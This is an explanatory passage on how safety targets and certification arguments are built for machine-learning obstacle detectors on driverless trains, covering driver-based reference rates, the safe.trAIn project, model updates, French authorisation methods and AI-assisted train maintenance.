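| Person or car, at night | Less than 60 m |

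A train that brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 990 metres to stop from 160 km/h. A driver who sees a person at 240 metres can stop in time only if the train is travelling at about 79 km/h or less. At higher speeds, the driver can sound the horn and reduce the force of the collision.

The same paper presents 711 new measurements from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. Orange or brown cubes appeared about 800 metres ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. The data give reaction times for different speeds, cube sizes and contrasts, but not the number of cubes the drivers missed, which is needed to calculate a PFD. The drivers also knew that cubes would appear and met several in each session, whereas a driver in service may go a year without meeting an obstacle.

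Lahneche and colleagues started from accidents instead. Railways record collisions but rarely the obstacles for which a driver stopped in time, so nobody knows how many obstacles there were. The researchers therefore assumed that a driver can never stop in time at night or in a curve. Every obstacle there would then cause an accident, and the accident rate would equal the obstacle rate. They also assumed that obstacles are just as common on straight track by day.

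In data from one European region, straight track by day made up 41.55% of train running but only 33.72% of 611 accidents. The share of collisions that drivers avoided there is therefore

1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) = 28%,

with an interval from 16% to 40%. Over all conditions, drivers avoided about 12%.

The true share may well be higher. The study counted any bend with a radius below 10 kilometres as a curve, and in the gentlest of these a driver can see more than 600 metres ahead past a hedge five metres from the middle of the track. If drivers do sometimes stop in time in curves, there were more obstacles than the study assumed, and drivers avoided more of them.

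### How the reference changes the target

Thomas and Conrad say that another common assumption, that a driver makes 10⁻³ errors per hour, leads to comparatively strict targets. To turn this rate into a PFD, an engineer needs to know how long each error lasts. The first two rows below use invented durations. The third uses the 1% error probability that safe.trAIn took from a 1993 study by Hinzen, and the last two use the accident data.

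| What the machine has to match | Permitted failures per obstacle | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| One error in 1,000 hours, lasting a minute | 0.0017% | SIL 4 |
| One error in 1,000 hours, lasting an hour | 0.1% | SIL 2, at the border with SIL 3 |
| One error in 100 tasks | 1% | Border of SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| Collisions not avoided in good visibility | 72% | None |
| Collisions not avoided in all conditions | 88% | None |

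The strictest target is about 50,000 times stricter than the loosest, although all five describe the same job.

The last two rows would be a poor basis for a detector's requirement. They include people the driver saw clearly but too late to stop for, and the accident records also cover suicides and thrown stones. A machine with the same range of vision would hit those people too, as well as every person it failed to detect. Thomas and Conrad see the accident figures as a reason to reconsider how to use the driver as a reference, and expect that good data could lead to substantially lower targets.

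A machine with better night vision than a driver could match the driver's overall record and still do worse by day. Suppose it sees as well at night as a driver does by day. On straight track, which accounts for 61% of running, it could avoid 28% of collisions, or 17% of the total. It could then fail in almost a third of the cases where it had a chance to stop and still match the driver's overall 12%. But by day it would avoid only 19% of collisions on straight track, compared with the driver's 28%.

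Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, give a more general reason to distrust such averages: a learned function may perform consistently badly in rare kinds of situation. They propose starting with the hazards of a particular line, checking them with drivers and against past incident reports, and deriving safety measures for each. Separate limits for day, night and other important conditions would at least prevent good results at night from hiding a loss of performance by day.

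Obstacle detection is also only part of the driver's job. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, interviewed eight people from the British railways. The interviewees explained that drivers have to know the positions of signals and level crossings kilometres in advance, and that learning a new route takes weeks or months. They welcomed technical assistance but saw little reason to remove drivers. They were recruited through the drivers' union ASLEF, so their preference is unsurprising, but a test with cubes cannot measure the route knowledge they described.

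### The argument safe.trAIn built

The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Siemens Mobility worked with research institutes, software companies and three TÜV organisations, which inspect and certify technical systems. It did not aim for a complete safety case, only for one detailed enough to show how the argument would work. The partners kept the structure of EN 50129 and added what they thought a learned component needed. Their argument has five pillars:

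- **Processes.** The development process addresses every known concern about AI and takes its conditions from a precisely defined operational design domain.
- **Unconventional redundancy.** Different sensors and different detection methods look for the same obstacle.
- **Understanding of causes.** Engineers examine why the system reaches its decisions, and look for misleading cues in the data.
- **Testing.** Tests on components and on the whole perception system use real and artificial data.
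- **Monitoring in operation.** The running system checks itself and watches for unfamiliar inputs.

No single pillar of the safety argument has to be sufficient by itself. For example, testing cannot cover every scene, so engineers also look for evidence that the detector responds to the person and not to the background. Meller and colleagues do not think a full explanation of the whole system is realistic, and instead ask for an adequate explanation of each component.

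The architecture implements the second pillar. A learned track detector first finds the rails in the camera image, and the system then marks three zones around the train's path. It only observes objects in the outermost zone, prepares to react to those in the warning zone, and brakes for anything in the danger zone. Cameras and lidar feed several detection paths, both learned and conventional. One person detector is a large network that labels every pixel. Another has only three layers, which makes it easier to explain.

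A fusion program combines the detections and tracks each object over time. To balance missed people against false alarms, it uses both a rule that requires several sensors to agree and one that requires only a single sensor. It also accounts for the uncertainty in each path. Two further monitors check the fusion program, and one of them looks for objects that appear or vanish implausibly.

The benefit of redundancy depends on how often the paths fail together. The final report gives no figure for this, so an assessor cannot calculate how much it contributes to meeting the 1% target.

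### From a concern to a requirement

The project listed 22 AI safety concerns, which are properties of learned systems that could make a train less safe. Engineers first identify the concerns that apply, then describe what each means for the system, derive verifiable requirements, and choose measurements and countermeasures for every phase of the model's life.

The project turned one concern, inaccurate labels, into a safety goal with three subgoals, each with its own verifiable requirements. People and software check the labels, and engineers measure how label errors affect the trained model.

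Labelling errors matter when the limit on missed detections is 1%. Suppose 1,000 people appear in the test images, but the annotators overlook ten who are barely visible. The detector finds 980 of the 990 labelled people, a recall of about 99%. If it also misses the ten unlabelled people, its true recall is 98%, and its miss rate is about twice the measured rate.

The project implemented 20 metrics to supply evidence about performance, robustness, explainability and data quality. One of them flags pairs of almost identical inputs with very different labels as possible labelling errors or difficult boundary cases. It would miss the ten people above if the annotators had overlooked everyone who looked like them.

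Unlike EN 50716, this list gives an assessor specific questions about a learned component. But a team could answer all 22 and still miss the target PFD of 1%, because the report describes no calculation that connects the limits on individual metrics to that figure.

### Updating the model without starting again

Railways usually update safety-related software at intervals of months or years, because each new assessment takes a long time. A learned detector may need changes more often, for example when it encounters a new kind of object. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes how safe.trAIn would handle this. MLOps (machine learning operations) is the practice of continually feeding experience from operation back into development.

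A revised model passes through these stages:

1. Engineers test the model alone on a set of test data.
2. They test it with the rest of the software in a simulated environment.
3. They repeat the tests on the train's own computer with real sensors.
4. The model runs on a train in shadow mode, in which it receives live data but controls nothing.
5. It controls a train on a test track.
6. Independent assessors examine the safety case, and the railway releases the model.
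7. The train monitors the model in service and collects unfamiliar cases for the next version.

When the model or its data change, software reruns the affected tests and updates the evidence in the safety case. The project demonstrated parts of this process with a track detector and a fusion component.

Automation saves work but does not increase the number of obstacles that trains meet. A fleet of 100 trains in shadow mode would meet fewer than 100 dangerous obstacles a year. It would need at least three years to collect the 299 faultless encounters that support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, and retraining the model would then put that evidence in doubt. Most of the evidence for each version therefore has to come from staged encounters and simulation. The safe.trAIn project tested with dummies of people and cars at a railway site in Berlin, and with artificial images.

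### What the assessors accepted

At the end of the project, the TÜV organisations assessed the concept and found the approach and its validation methods plausible and easy to follow, with a reservation about the system's prototype stage. Their opinion covers how such a train could be shown to be safe, not whether the prototype is safe. The TÜVs were also partners in the project, whereas a real approval would require independent assessors.

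The final report does not give the prototype's recall, so nobody outside the project can compare it with the 1% target. The most concrete results for other companies are two German specifications, one for AI terminology in railways and one for describing a train's operational design domain.

Two other German projects have avoided the problem of showing that learned obstacle detection is safe. ARTE, which studies GoA3 on a line in Lower Saxony, focuses on deterministic technology for its safety functions. AutomatedTrain, which moves empty trains to and from their parking tracks, uses no AI to detect obstacles. Siemens Mobility takes part in AutomatedTrain, although it argued in safe.trAIn that conventional technology is not enough for obstacle detection on open lines. Both positions can hold if obstacle detection is easier on slow trains without passengers, but they suggest that the company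 does not expect learned detection to be approved soon.

### The French method and its three levels

In 2023, Tonk and others published a safety method for the autonomous-train programme at the French research institute Railenium. As Thomas and Conrad describe it, engineers work at three levels in turn: the whole train, then the systems that contain machine learning, such as perception, and finally the learned software component. Each level has its own safety activities and technical measures.

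The safe.trAIn safety case has two levels, the perception system and its components. The French method's top level matters because it allows solutions that the other levels don't, such as reducing the speed limit in rain or fencing part of the line.

The middle level matters because a second sensor, a map or a conventional check has to supply the integrity that the learned component lacks. Thomas and Conrad expect that component alone to reach only basic integrity or perhaps the first safety level. Neither project has published a worked example that traces a numerical target from the train down to the component and back up.

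### What trials and regulators add

*D38.4* (2026), from Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, describes the most recent trial, in which a GoA4 demonstrator train moved between a yard and station platforms, ran on the main line, and coupled and uncoupled. The train used stereo cameras and lidar to look for signals and obstacles, and a collision avoidance system combined their output with information from the train's protection and control systems. Staff at a centre in Utrecht could monitor the train and take over remotely.

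Such a trial shows that the parts work together on a real railway. It provides little evidence for a PFD of 1%, since a train may run for more than a year without meeting a dangerous obstacle. The remote centre also brings back a human driver, who needs a reliable connection and enough time to react.

In France, Boucault and colleagues set out four requirements for authorising learned components:

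- The supplier demonstrates a level of accuracy for a defined area of use.
- Somebody monitors whether that accuracy lasts, because even a new tint on the windscreen in front of a camera could reduce it.
- After an accident, investigators can reproduce what the component did, using the same version and a recording of its inputs.
- Human operators have the skills and tools to question its output.

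They expect the argument for accuracy to be partly statistical, since a formal proof seems out of reach. They leave open how many tests are enough, whether the model must stop learning before it enters service, and whether approval should expire. The third requirement suits safe.trAIn's frequent updates only if the railway keeps every version it has used.

### When the model only advises an inspector

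The same European rules apply to maintenance, where a mistake has a less immediate effect. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes ARGO, a Deutsche Bahn project with a robot that photographs high-speed trains from below. A learned model would compare each part in the photographs with its normal appearance and flag anomalies such as a torn electrical connection.

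ARGO also lacked a suitable code of practice and a similar system, so the team turned to explicit risk estimation. The team can compare people and machines more directly than a driverless train project can, because the robot and a human inspector would examine the same trains for a set period. Regular inspections keep providing new comparisons, but real breakages are rare enough that the team also needs artificial images.

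The robot may miss a defect that the inspector finds, but find one that the inspector missed. Walter and Hegemann leave open whether the second can make up for the first, and the same question applies to drivers. They suggest that one could allow this only between functions with the same SIL, so that a robot could not offset a missed brake defect by spotting a less critical fault.

The eventual aim of ARGO is to replace part of the manual inspection. Systems that only assist inspectors are already in use, including a Finnish scanner that checks for loose bolts and broken springs and a Swiss train that checks for damaged rails. They have not yet proved reliable enough to replace manual inspection entirely.

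A model that only assists a human can still do harm. Boucault and colleagues point out that when a model wrongly flags nothing, the human has no output to question. Suppose an inspector and a model each miss 5% of defects. If the inspector still examines everything, the model can only help. If the inspector examines only what the model has flagged, 5% of defects never reach the inspector, who then misses 5% of the rest. Together they miss 9.75%, almost twice as many as the inspector would miss alone.
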